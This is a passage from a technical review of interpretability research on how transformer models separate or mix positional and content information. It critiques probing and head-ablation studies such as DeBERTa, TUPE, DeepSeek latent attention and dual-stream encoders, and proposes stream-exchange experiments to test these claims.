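Selecting heads on some data and testing them on other data guards against choosing heads that happen to suit particular prompts. Li and colleagues used separate batches, but in three of the four orders, all prompts with the same count are identical, so the batches contained the same texts. Their test on ordinary language is more convincing. The model read 16 reports, for example about whether an item was open or closed, and had to decide which state had more support. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts lowered its accuracy by 8.2 points from 77.2%,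 while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. However, the random heads weren't matched to the chosen ones for output size, and the chosen heads may help to write "yes" or "no" instead of weighing the reports.

Neither study shows a double dissociation, which would be stronger evidence that two groups of heads do different jobs. It could look like this, with invented accuracies:

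| | Counting back | Matching letters |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| Without group P | 55% | 88% |
| Without group S | 87% | 50% |

In the last row, matching letters suffers more than counting back, so counting back isn't simply a more fragile task that any damage would affect more. Even so, this result wouldn't determine how to divide an effect in a task that needs both groups, such as the first example in this section.

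### What averaging over positions hides

Li and colleagues intervened on the heads only at the last position of the prompt. When they ablated the same heads at the symbol positions instead, the count effect fell by less than 6%. So a head can be essential at one position but have little effect at others.

Automatic methods for finding circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task, often ignore this difference by adding up each connection's importance over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, and one that matters greatly at a single position can rank below one that matters slightly at many. In GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, correcting either error changed about 17% of the top 1% of connections,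 while repeating the same calculation on different data changed about 4%.

One method scores each connection separately at every position and includes attention connections between positions. In several tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's answers with far fewer connections. To handle texts of different lengths, the method uses a schema that gives the same label to spans with the same role, so "war" in one text and "Black Plague" in another can both be labeled "Subject".

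A schema requires the labelled spans to appear in the same order in every text. In the sentences about Tim, "first noun" and "second noun" meet this condition, but "tool" and "container" don't if half of the texts reverse them. Using the rank labels and averaging over both orders would mix the effects of the key and the box. Analysing each order separately avoids this. A connection follows rank if it matters at the first noun in both orders, and it follows the tool if it moves with the key from the first noun to the second.

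## Do separate streams inside the model keep the two apart?

Designers can also build a model to keep position and content separate from the start, rather than disentangling them after training. How well this isolates the two depends on what is separated: the terms of the attention score, the key vectors, the vectors stored from layer to layer, or the permission to write to those vectors. In all the designs below, position and content mix again somewhere, and experimenters must know where in order to reliably attribute a model's behavior to one or the other.

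### Separate terms in the score

The oldest of these designs separate content from position only in the attention logit. In BERT, an encoder that adds position vectors to its embeddings, the first layer's logit is the sum of the four terms described earlier, and the same two matrices process words and positions. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives each token a content vector and takes the positional part from a separate table of vectors for relative distance. It keeps the content-content term and both cross-terms but drops the position-position term because that term adds little when positions are relative.

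The cross-terms let content influence which distances get more attention. The vector for "it" could raise the logit of whatever is four tokens back, while another word's vector could do so for a different distance. He and colleagues intend this, pointing out that "deep" and "learning" depend on each other much more when they are adjacent than when they are in different sentences.

Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, removed the cross-terms instead. They had plotted all four terms for a trained BERT model, and the two cross-terms looked nearly uniform. Their model, TUPE, computes

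s(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ · W_K xⱼ + U_Q pᵢ · U_K pⱼ) / √(2d),

where x is a token's running vector, p is the vector for its absolute index, and U_Q and U_K are matrices used only for positions. The second term is the same in every layer, so the model calculates it once. TUPE's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 84.5, compared with 83.0 for BERT with the same training data. TUPE also treats the special token that summarises a text differently, so removing the cross-terms may not explain the whole gain.

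In both designs, an experimenter can measure exactly how much each term contributes to a logit in any layer. No layer updates the position vectors, so they stay free of content, but the content vectors pick up information about position. He and colleagues compute the values from content alone, but the weights used to average those values still depend on distance. From the second layer on, the "content" vector of "it" can therefore differ according to which noun was nearer, and so can the content-content term.

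DeBERTa combines content and position a second time, just before it predicts a hidden word, by adding absolute position. Pengcheng He and colleagues justify this with the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall". If "store" and "mall" are both hidden, each follows "new", and absolute position helps the model tell which is the subject.

### Separate keys

Multi-head latent attention, the DeepSeek design mentioned earlier, separates the keys. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer turns a token's running vector h into a much smaller compressed state, from which every head computes a content key and a value. The layer also computes a rotary key from h, which all heads share. The logit is

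s(i, j) = (content query · content key + rotary query · rotary key) / √(d + d_R),

where d and d_R are the lengths of the two kinds of key. The purpose is to save memory, since the model has to store only the compressed state and the rotary key for each earlier token. Other developers have adopted the design. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes a Kimi model that stores both in a single vector of 576 numbers per token.

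The architecture separates rotated keys from unrotated ones, but this does not separate position from content. The rotary key and the compressed state both come from the same vector h. The rotary part is an ordinary RoPE score, so it includes the content angles that shift the preferred distance, and a head could even use its slowest planes to match words. The vector h can also contain position from earlier layers, which the compressed state can keep. In Gu and colleagues' formula for this design, the same content terms appear twice, once multiplied by a factor that depends on distance and once unchanged.

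The model adds the logits from the two parts and then applies one softmax, so the parts' effects on the attention weights multiply. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this loosely as adding two sets of attention weights. The review also notes that DeepSeek had reported no ablation of the separate rotary key, so the key's contribution to performance is unknown.

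DeepSeek has since given up this separation. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one entry, compressed from several tokens, serves as both key and value, and RoPE rotates its last 64 coordinates. This breaks a pattern that *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) finds in most modern encodings, which put position into the attention score and keep it out of the values. Without a correction, the head's output would carry the absolute index of every entry it attends to. The model therefore rotates the output back by the querying token's index i. If R(n) is the rotation for index n, an entry v at index j contributes

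R(−i) R(j) v = R(j − i) v,

multiplied by its attention weight. The content reaches the querying token already rotated by the distance. Earlier, a RoPE head that copied "box" left no record of how far back the box was. A head of this newer kind can copy both, and later layers could read the distance from the running vector.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the next model in the series, drops the extra positional signal that its predecessor added while compressing tokens. The stated reasons are simplicity and training efficiency, so the change isn't an attempt to remove positional information from the content.

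### Separate vectors in every layer

Lequeu and colleagues separated the stored vectors themselves. Their encoder has six layers with six heads each. Every token has a vector of 48 numbers for absolute position and another of 720 numbers, which they call semantic. The two vectors have their own queries, keys and values in every layer. A learned bias for relative distance has no vector and acts only on the logit:

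s(i, j) = semantic term + position term + distance bias.

One softmax turns this sum into attention weights, and the head uses the same weights to average the semantic values and the position values. The feed-forward part then takes both vectors together as input and produces a separate result for each. After the last layer, the model predicts hidden words from the semantic vector alone.

Lequeu and colleagues trained this model and three ordinary 720-dimensional encoders of the same depth on about 22 billion tokens of web text. They tested all four on GLUE, on MTEB, which measures how well a model's vectors represent whole texts, and on SQuAD, which measures how well a model answers questions from a passage.

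| Test | Position vectors | Distance bias | RoPE | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MTEB, average | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| SQuAD, exact matches | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Separation barely reduced performance on these tests, although the separated model also had about 6% more parameters. On Flash-Holmes, a collection of probing tests for 65 linguistic phenomena, the separated model had the best score or tied for it on 42. Its largest gain was on sentence order, where it scored 0.89, compared with 0.63 for a RoPE model of equal width. The published scores for the encoder with position vectors and the encoder with a distance bias are identical on all 65 phenomena. Two different models are very unlikely to have identical scores throughout, so this may be a copying error, and the RoPE models are the safer comparison.

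Training made little use of the 48 position numbers. Two directions account for 94.1% of the variance in the table of starting position vectors, compared with 23.4% in the encoder with ordinary position vectors. The values along both directions form slow waves over the 512 positions, which separate the beginning of a document from its end but hardly distinguish index 3 from index 6. Lequeu and colleagues suggest that a model needs only simple information about absolute position when it also has a distance bias. But variance doesn't measure importance, and the model might still tell neighbouring tokens apart using a third direction, which has 2.3% of the variance and changes quickly from one position to the next.

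To find out what each head depends on, they removed one part of the logit at a time and recalculated the attention. If A(j) is the original weight on token j and A′(j) the new one, the score of the removed part is

Σⱼ A(j) · ln(A(j) / A′(j)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the weights don't change. Scores averaged over 500 documents showed that 9 of the 36 heads specialised in semantic matching. The position term strongly affected the other 27. No head depended mainly on the distance bias, but the bias helped the semantic heads. For example, two heads in the last layer attended to tokens similar to the current one, and the bias kept them from attending to the current token itself.

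These scores aren't proportional to each term's contribution to the logit. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and the semantic term raises the logit of one over the other by 2, while the position term adds 1 more. Removing the semantic term gives a score of 0.17, and removing the position term gives 0.03. The semantic term therefore accounts for 85% of the total score but only two thirds of the logit difference. The scores also measure changes in attention, so they don't show how much the model's predictions would change.

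### Content in the position stream

The two streams are named for what the designers put in them at the start. But during training, the position stream came to represent the structure of the document. The position term's attention patterns showed blocks that matched sentences and paragraphs.

Token indices alone don't show where a sentence ends. The position stream also needs information about content, such as full stops and line breaks, which it can get through the joint feed-forward part. When Lequeu and colleagues trained another version with a separate feed-forward part for each stream, the position stream did not learn document structure. The two streams still shared their attention weights in that version, so a head could in principle have found the last full stop and copied its position vector, but this was apparently not enough.

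Every word has the same index in "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and "Tim saw a key and a box; he used it." In the model with the joint feed-forward part, the position vectors of "box" and "it" could still be further apart in the first text, because a sentence boundary lies between them. If a head then treated "box" differently in the two texts, the change would appear in the position term, even though a punctuation mark caused it.

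The evidence for this structure comes mainly from plots of example documents. Lequeu and colleagues also trained a probe on the position stream, and it did well at predicting which sentence a token belongs to, counting from the start of the document. But sentence numbers rise with the token's index, so a probe could predict them fairly well from the index alone. The version with separate feed-forward parts is stronger evidence because it blocks one way content could reach the position stream.

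A stream's contents therefore depend on what is allowed to write to it, and giving it its own vectors isn't enough to keep other kinds of information out. Kerce and Fox's Late Fusion Architecture addresses this by keeping its streams independent until a late stage.

### Position in the semantic stream

Probes also found position in streams whose labels don't suggest it. The table gives R² for linear probes on each stream of Lequeu and colleagues' model.

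| What the probe predicts | Position stream, first layer | Position stream, fifth layer | Semantic stream, first layer | Semantic stream, fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index in the document | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Sentence number | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Progress through the sentence | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

The position stream was almost useless for predicting how far through its sentence a token is. The semantic stream predicted this with an R² of up to 0.76, in the third layer. An experimenter who examined only the position stream would probably miss any preference the model has for nouns near the end of a sentence.

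Some of this information comes from the words themselves, but R² rose from 0.42 in the first layer to 0.73 in the second, so the model seems to add more. The distance bias is a plausible source of the increase, since it affects which semantic values a token receives. The document index is also partly readable from the semantic stream, although less so in later layers.

Complete separation would make the position stream useless in this model. Predictions come only from the semantic vector, so position can affect a prediction only by changing that vector. Since an encoder has no causal mask to supply information about word order, a model whose semantic stream was never influenced by position would make the same prediction for a hidden word however the other words were arranged. A language model that uses word order must therefore let position affect the representation it predicts from.

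However, predicting words from the semantic vector alone does protect the position vector. Lequeu and colleagues trained another version that predicted words from both vectors, and much of the positional information in its last layer disappeared. They think this also explains why the encoder with ordinary position vectors loses most of its positional information in that layer. Word prediction depends mainly on content, so training does little to preserve positional information that doesn't help.

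The nine "semantic" heads should be interpreted with the same caution as the stream they read. Their main term comes from vectors that encode how far a token is through its sentence. The ablation score would therefore count a head as semantic even if it used that information to attend to the ends of sentences.

### A compressed state called content-only

The same gap between label and contents appears in a study of latent attention from July 2026. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer decoder with 114 million parameters, in which the running vector has 512 numbers and the compressed state 128. They fine-tuned it on simple stories and then trained linear probes on both vectors, using 12,800 tokens. For position, they divided each passage of 128 tokens into 16 equal parts, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In layer 12, the probes had these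 accuracies:

| Property | Compressed state | Running vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Token identity | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position | 21.7% | 37.2% |

S and colleagues conclude that the compressed state represents only content and that the model relies entirely on the rotary keys for position. They describe 21.7% as barely above chance.

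It is about three and a half times chance. The running vector beats chance by 31 percentage points and the compressed state by 15.5, so half of the advantage survives compression. S and colleagues warn against such ratios because the running vector's accuracy is low, and they recommend the absolute figure instead. But that low accuracy also weakens their conclusion, because if the running vector has little readable information about the index, the compressed state has little to discard.

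The figures also don't show that the compression removes position selectively. The compressed state has only a quarter as many dimensions as the running vector, and a probe on it also identifies the token much less often. A useful control would be to reduce the running vector to 128 dimensions at random and run the same probes. If accuracy on position also fell to about 22%, the loss would be due to the smaller size of the compressed state, not a learned division of labour.

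The figures don't prove that the compressed state holds an index separate from the words, either. Position accuracy ranged from 13% to 22% across the layers tested. A probe that always recognised the first eight tokens of a passage and guessed among the other 15 parts would score 12.5%. The words alone could therefore account for the lowest results if many passages open with stock phrases such as "Once upon a time". Testing the probe on unfamiliar words would help to rule this out.

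The figures do support the narrower claim that, in this model, a linear probe can read whether a token is a character equally well from both vectors, but can read the approximate index less well from the compressed state than from the running vector. The study didn't probe distance, rank or progress through the sentence. In Lequeu and colleagues' model, progress through the sentence was much easier to read from the semantic stream than the document index was, so a low score for the index is weak evidence about the other senses of position.

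Testing the claim that the model relies entirely on the rotary keys would require an intervention. S and colleagues didn't remove those keys or replace the compressed state with one from another text. They acknowledge most of these limits, including that they used only one training run and only linear probes, and present the work as a starting point.

### From separated models to ordinary decoders

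A model trained with separate streams may have learned to divide its work in a way that an ordinary model never does. The evidence of mixing applies to ordinary models better than the evidence of specialisation does. If content enters a position stream that has its own vectors, queries and keys, an ordinary residual stream has fewer barriers to keep it out. But the nine semantic heads may be specialised because of the architecture, and a standard model may not have equivalents.

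In one direct comparison, Lequeu and colleagues used the hidden states of the three ordinary encoders to predict both streams of their own model. All three predicted the semantic stream about equally well, but only the encoder with position vectors contained the information in the position stream. So the results about document structure may apply to models with position vectors, while encoders with RoPE or a distance bias apparently have no close counterpart to the position stream. The comparison shows what information can be predicted from the hidden states, but not that the models use it in the same way. All four models are also small and read at most 512 tokens.

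Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because a decoder can infer position from its causal mask. Deleting the position term and the distance bias from a decoder with the same two streams would therefore still leave some positional information in the semantic stream.

Some recent decoders alternate layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens with layers that attend to the whole text and have no positional encoding. Kimi K3 has a similar design but uses a different kind of local layer. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found that the attention logit in the full-text layers still favours nearby tokens, even though it has no positional term.

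They explain this by the overlap between windows. Suppose a local layer gives equal weight to the last w tokens. Two tokens at distance d then receive averages that share w − d of their w value vectors. If the value vectors are unrelated to one another, the similarity (cosine) of the two averages is about

1 − d/w for d up to w, and 0 beyond that.

With an attention window of 64 tokens, direct neighbours share 63 value vectors, and tokens 32 places apart share half, so nearby tokens have similar running vectors. A later layer can learn queries and keys that respond to this similarity, which gives nearby tokens higher attention logits. If every layer attended to all the text so far, the tokens at indices 1,000 and 990 would share 99% of their value vectors, and similarity would be a poor indicator of distance.

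Real attention isn't uniform, so Dawes and colleagues also measured the effect in models with up to 350 million parameters. The preference for nearby tokens was weak in the full-text logits before training and appeared early in training. Models with smaller windows, which make the similarity fall off faster, also predicted text better. That fits the explanation, but Dawes and colleagues didn't remove the preference to see whether the models needed it.

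They also cite earlier work by Puvvada and colleagues. In that work, probes could read the absolute index from decoders that had no positional encoding and attended to the whole text in every layer, but not from decoders with alternating layers. A test for absolute index alone, like the one on the compressed state, could therefore detect no positional information in a model whose attention depends on distance.

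## Do interventions on separated models support the attribution?

In a model with separate streams, an experimenter can go beyond probing by suppressing the parts that depend on position and checking whether the model still uses meaning. Kerce and Fox did this with their Late Fusion Architecture (LFA), which gives each token a token vector that no layer changes and a context vector that every layer adds to.

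They argue that a standard transformer mixes position with meaning in the first layer, before its representations of meaning have developed, so nobody can later remove one without damaging the other. LFA keeps position and meaning in separate streams until the final prediction, so each can develop independently and the heads that track position stay identifiable even in the last layers. Suppressing those heads should therefore leave meaning intact.

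The main results fit this prediction. Suppressing the heads lowered a measure of preference for the more suitable noun by 0.158 standard deviations in LFA, 0.298 in a standard transformer and 0.672 in a more constrained variant. But the paper's tables and equations suggest other explanations for the small effect in LFA and leave it unclear whether either stream is a position stream.

### The models and the measurements

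Let T be the token vectors and E the context vectors. T holds the words' embeddings, and E starts at zero. Each layer then computes

E′ = E + attention + feed-forward.

The feed-forward part takes the sum T + E as input. Attention computes its queries and keys from the same sum but its values from T alone. When a head attends from "it" to "box", both streams can influence the attention weights. The head then copies its share of the embedding of "box" from T and adds it to E at "it", so the head doesn't belong to either stream.

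Kerce and Fox trained four models with 13 to 22 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. In the table, "separate channels" means the computations for different heads can't exchange information within that part of the layer.

| Model | Fixed token stream | Separate channels | Validation loss | Suppressed heads | Effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | no | none | 1.811 | 3 | −0.298 |
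| D-Cas | yes | none | 1.840 | none given | none given |
| LFA | yes | attention | 1.906 | 7 | −0.158 |
| CFM | yes | attention and feed-forward | 2.102 | 5 | −0.672 |

They chose the heads using a Token-Position Dependence Score (PDS), which measures how much a head's attention to a noun varies with the noun's position. They call heads with a PDS above 0.075 recency heads. To suppress a head, they multiplied its output by 0, and in further tests by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

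The outcome was a Semantic Preference Score (SPS), which compares attention on a suitable noun, such as the key, with attention on a distractor, such as the box. Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by its standard deviation. The test set had 58 cases, drawn from 12 pairs of texts like the two sentences about Tim.

### Three models share the same streams

The abstract contrasts LFA's −0.158 with a "catastrophic" −0.672 in "baselines". The second figure comes from CFM, which has the same fixed token stream as LFA, so a lack of separate streams can't explain why CFM does so much worse. In one passage, Kerce and Fox attribute CFM's result to dense attention that immediately mixes position and meaning, but according to their appendix, CFM has separate attention channels and the same stream rules as LFA.

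The standard transformer is the more relevant baseline, and its effect is less than twice as large as LFA's. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the streams, because LFA also has separate attention channels. Comparing the standard transformer with D-Cas would, since they differ only in D-Cas's fixed token stream, but D-Cas is missing from the table of effect sizes. The authors report that D-Cas developed no specialised heads and conclude that a fixed stream isn't enough by itself.

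### A small effect on a tiny preference

The raw preference scores give a different picture from the effect sizes.

| | LFA | CFM |
|---|---|---|
| SPS before suppression | 0.0058 | 0.0201 |
| SPS after suppression | 0.0008 | 0.0068 |
| Share of the preference lost | 86% | 66% |
| Cohen's d | −0.158 | −0.672 |
| Cohen's d if the preference had fallen to zero | −0.18 | −1.02 |

LFA lost a larger share of its preference than CFM did, and CFM still had a stronger preference after suppression than LFA had before it. Kerce and Fox attribute LFA's drop to the loss of position tracking and say that semantic processing remains intact. But little remained of LFA's SPS, which is their measure of semantic preference.

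The last row follows from the others. A drop of 0.0050 that equals 0.158 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of about 0.032. The initial preference was only 0.18 standard deviations, so even eliminating it would have counted as a small effect. Because of this floor effect, LFA could hardly have produced a large Cohen's d unless the preference had reversed.

The percentage lost is also an unreliable measure of damage, because percentages are unstable when the starting value is tiny. The safest reading is that LFA's heads barely preferred the suitable noun before the intervention, so there was little semantic preference to preserve or remove.

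### The suppressed heads also handle meaning

A heatmap of PDS values shows which seven heads in LFA exceed the threshold. In the paper's notation, L4.H3 is head 3 of layer 4, with both counted from 0.

| Head | L5.H0 | L4.H3 | L4.H5 | L4.H0 | L5.H4 | L3.H2 | L3.H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDS | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

L4.H3 is also LFA's best head for coreference, the task of linking a pronoun to the right noun. It attended most strongly to the correct noun in 14 of 29 cases (48.3%). In the audits that Kerce and Fox propose for medicine and law, L5.H0 is the position head and L4.H3 is the semantic head. In their intervention, they suppressed both as recency heads.

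The seven also include three of the six heads that they elsewhere call position-invariant. The groups can overlap because a head counts as invariant if it favours the same noun in both orders, even if it attends to that noun more strongly in one order than in the other. The overlap shows that a head can have a high PDS without ignoring meaning.

A low PDS doesn't show that a head tracks meaning either. A head that never gives "key" more than 2% of its attention will score low whatever the word order, because its attention to "key" can't vary by more than two percentage points. Selecting heads by high PDS therefore tends to pick those that attend to the nouns, and these are often the heads that matter for coreference. In the standard transformer, too, the suppressed heads include the best coreference head, L1.H5. Because the experiment removed important noun-tracking heads from both models,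 it can't show what removing position alone would do.

The PDS also doesn't measure which position a head favours, so a "recency" head might prefer the first noun. The effect sizes concern only the semantic score, so they don't show whether suppression reduced either model's positional bias. To show that a group of heads handles position but not meaning, an experimenter has to measure the effects of suppression on both, as in a double dissociation.

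The evidence that position dissolves in the standard transformer is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract compares a maximum PDS of 0.276 in LFA with 0.058 in the standard transformer, but 0.058 is the maximum in the standard transformer's last layer. Its maximum across all layers is 0.19, in layer 1. The abstract also says that position dissolves at the third of six layers, yet a head in the fifth layer has a PDS of 0.12.

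### Late heads have little left to influence

The SPS is based on attention, while the gate acts on a head's output, which can only change attention in later layers. Two of the seven heads suppressed in LFA are in the last layer, so suppressing them can't change where any head attends. The other five can affect at most the 12 heads of layers 4 and 5. In the standard transformer, the heatmap shows the suppressed heads in layers 0, 1 and 4, so their outputs can affect up to 30 heads. The effect should therefore be smaller in LFA even if its position heads are as closely tied to meaning as the standard transformer's.

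One reported result doesn't fit this description. When Kerce and Fox suppressed only LFA's top-ranked head, the SPS rose by 0.00215. Their view predicts a rise when a recency head is removed, because a preference based on meaning should then be clearer, but the heatmap's top head is L5.H0, which is in the last layer.

The gate may also scale the suppressed head's own attention when the SPS is calculated. If so, and if the score averages all 36 heads, L5.H0 would have favoured the distractor by 0.077, and setting its contribution to zero would raise the average by 0.077/36, or about 0.002. The change would then come entirely from zeroing that one term, and the rest of the model could have worked exactly as before. The paper doesn't specify which heads the score averages, so readers can't tell how much of the seven-head result has the same cause.

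Another limitation is that Kerce and Fox measured only attention. Timkey and Linzen's experiment showed that a large change in attention need not produce a matching change in the output. To show that LFA still uses meaning, Kerce and Fox would need to measure next-word probabilities.

### Controls and stated limits

The experiment has some strengths. LFA had the smallest effect size even though it lost the most heads, 7 of 36. Kerce and Fox also suppressed random heads and heads with the lowest PDS, and they varied the gate in steps. LFA responded gradually, while the standard transformer and CFM dropped steeply even at a gate of 0.75. The effect stayed below 0.2 in LFA and above 0.5 in CFM for each type of noun pair they tested, such as tool and container or possessor and possession.

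Gaps and inconsistencies in the published details limit what these checks can establish. The table of effect sizes covers only the recency heads, not the controls. In the plots of gradual suppression, the third panel is labelled "DeBERTa", but the caption describes CFM. According to the appendix, every intervention used a fixed number of top-ranked heads, at most five, which would make the results independent of the PDS threshold. But the main result for LFA involves seven heads, the same number that exceed the threshold.

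Another check compared texts where the tool came first with texts where the container came first. The effect of suppression differed between the two orders by less than 0.01 in LFA and by more than 0.05 in the standard transformer. If these are differences in SPS, the 0.01 bound for LFA is larger than its entire preference of 0.0058, so the check can't rule out an effect as large as the preference.

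The paper presents the work as a proof of concept and lists three limitations: the experiments tested only recency bias in coreference, someone still has to choose the heads to suppress, and the results may not carry over to models a hundred times larger.

### Neither stream is a position stream

Kerce and Fox say that position is in T and meaning is in E, but in their equations T contains only word embeddings. The vector for "key" is the same wherever the word appears, so it can't encode position. They don't explain how LFA receives information about word order, though it must receive some, because its heads attend differently when the nouns are swapped.

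None of the likely ways of giving the model position information produces a stream for position alone. Added position vectors would put both the word and its index into T. A rotary encoding, a distance bias or a causal mask would act through attention, which writes its results to E, the stream meant for meaning.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), a companion paper on the same kind of architecture, describes the streams more cautiously. It says that they separate input-token-derived information from contextual information, and contrasts this with separating content from position. Its step-by-step specification doesn't include a positional encoding either.

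The companion paper removes or replaces whole streams and measures the effect on the model's output. In the model it tests, attention updates the token stream and the feed-forward part updates the context stream. Removing the token stream raised the validation loss by 36%, from 2.85 to 3.89, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with the embeddings of random words raised the loss by 28%. Kerce and Fox write that random words did more damage than removal, but in their figures removal raised the loss more.

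These results show that the model depends more on one stream than on the other. They don't separate position from content, because removing the token stream deletes both the words and any information about their order that attention has added to that stream.

The two papers may not be independent evidence. Both report that head 3 of layer 4 resolves 48.3% of the coreference cases, although one lists TinyStories as the training text and the other lists a collection of grade-school teaching materials. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely, so the papers may describe the same model.

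### Experiments that come closer

A better test would swap one stream between two texts. No published study appears to have done this with streams built into the architecture. Lequeu and colleagues removed one stream's term from the attention logit but did not swap streams between texts. In their study of DeepSeek's latent attention, S and colleagues added noise to three early tokens. They recorded how much each layer's compressed state changed and weighted this by the drop in the correct next word's probability. They never restored an undisturbed state, and they describe the measure as correlational.

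The closest design comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They trained a single attention head to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden variables. To locate the first variable, they held the second constant and compared how queries interact with keys that do and don't match them on the first. They then swapped the parts of two items' key vectors that encoded the first variable, the second, or both.

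Swapping both parts moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. When the two variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, so swapping one would also have disturbed the other. This limit of the method also matters for built-in streams.

Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Among other things, they looked for the directions in which these models represent order and names when they link items in a list. This shows that an experimenter can swap one kind of information at a time in an ordinary model. However, the experimenter has to define the features in advance and find them after training, and the trained head's result is again about attention.

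Anyone running such an exchange must also define position. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, the answers depended on rank but hardly on index, so a test of index alone would have suggested that position doesn't matter. Countries moved to later indices did become slightly more probable, but this happened whichever name they belonged to.

### Exchanging one stream at a time

Suppose a model has a position stream and a content stream, and an experimenter runs it on three texts:

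- original: "Tim saw a key and a box. The thing he used was the"
- reordered: "Tim saw a box and a key. The thing he used was the"
- reworded: "Tim saw a key and a box. The thing he filled was the"

The reordered text contains the same words in a different order. The reworded text replaces one word without moving the others, which makes the box the better answer. The outcome is the model's log-odds of "key" over "box" as the next word.

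In this invented example, "used" adds 3 to the log-odds and "filled" subtracts 3. The last noun gains 1 over the first. The log-odds are 2 for the original text, 4 for the reordered text and −4 for the reworded text. Reordering therefore raises the log-odds by 2, and rewording lowers them by 6. The question is which stream carries each change.

To test the attribution, the experimenter replaces one stream in the original run, after a certain layer, with the same stream from another text. The replacement covers all tokens and matches them by word, so "key" in the original receives the position vector that "key" had in the reordered text. Matching by place would instead give "key" the position vector of "box". Before the first layer, that would change nothing, because both words are at index 3, which has the same position vector in every text.

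The table shows how the output would change in four cases.

| | Reordered text: position stream | Reordered text: content stream | Reordered text: both | Reworded text: position stream | Reworded text: content stream | Reworded text: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Leakage | +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Route outside the streams | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

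With separation, each stream carries the full effect of one change and none of the other. With leakage, the content stream carries half of the order effect, and the position stream carries a little of the effect of "filled".

When the two streams interact, swapping only one of them between the original and reordered texts doesn't change the output, but swapping both changes it by 2. This could happen if a later layer responds to order only when both streams come from the same text.

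In the last row, even exchanging both streams doesn't reproduce the full effect of reordering. The rest of the effect must reach the output through something else, such as a distance bias or the causal mask.

The experimenter should repeat the exchange after every layer, because a model that shows separation before the first layer may show leakage three layers later. Before the first layer, the content stream contains only words, so it can't yet carry any effect of reordering. Lequeu and colleagues' encoder would be a good test case, because its position stream appears to encode sentence boundaries. If the model uses those boundaries, the output should change when that stream is exchanged between two texts that are identical except that one has a full stop where the other has a semicolon.

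Built-in streams have an advantage over the trained directions that Makelov and colleagues criticised, because the architecture defines what to exchange and nobody has to search for a direction that gives the desired answer. But combining streams from two texts can still create a state that never arises in normal use, and the output may change only because of this disturbance. Random disturbance is unlikely to produce the specific amount that separation predicts, +2, across many noun pairs. Exchanging streams between texts that differ only in an irrelevant name, such as Tim instead of Sam, would show how much the procedure itself changes the output.

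### Which results would count against the attribution

If exchanging only the content stream with that of the reordered text greatly changed a model's preference for the last noun, that would be the strongest evidence against the claim that the position stream carries this preference. Both texts contain the same words, so the content stream would have to be carrying information about word order. Suppressing position heads or deleting the position stream would then remove only part of the positional influence.

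A large interaction would undermine the claim differently, because the effect could not be attributed to either stream alone. If reordering the text changes the output but exchanging the position stream does not, whether alone or together with the other stream, then the position stream's label is wrong for this behaviour and the order effect has another source.

The results support the claim only if exchanging the position stream reproduces the effect of reordering the text and the other exchanges behave as in the first row. If reordering the text doesn't change the output, a null result is uninformative because there is no order effect to trace.

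For LFA, the equations already determine the result of exchanging T. T contains only embeddings, so "key" and "box" have the same token vectors in both orders, and the exchange can't change the output. Any order effect must come through E or from outside the two streams, which contradicts the claim that position is in T. The claim could be true only if the embeddings include position vectors that the equations omit. Exchanging T would then reveal them, but T would also contain the words, so suppressing T would remove both position and content.
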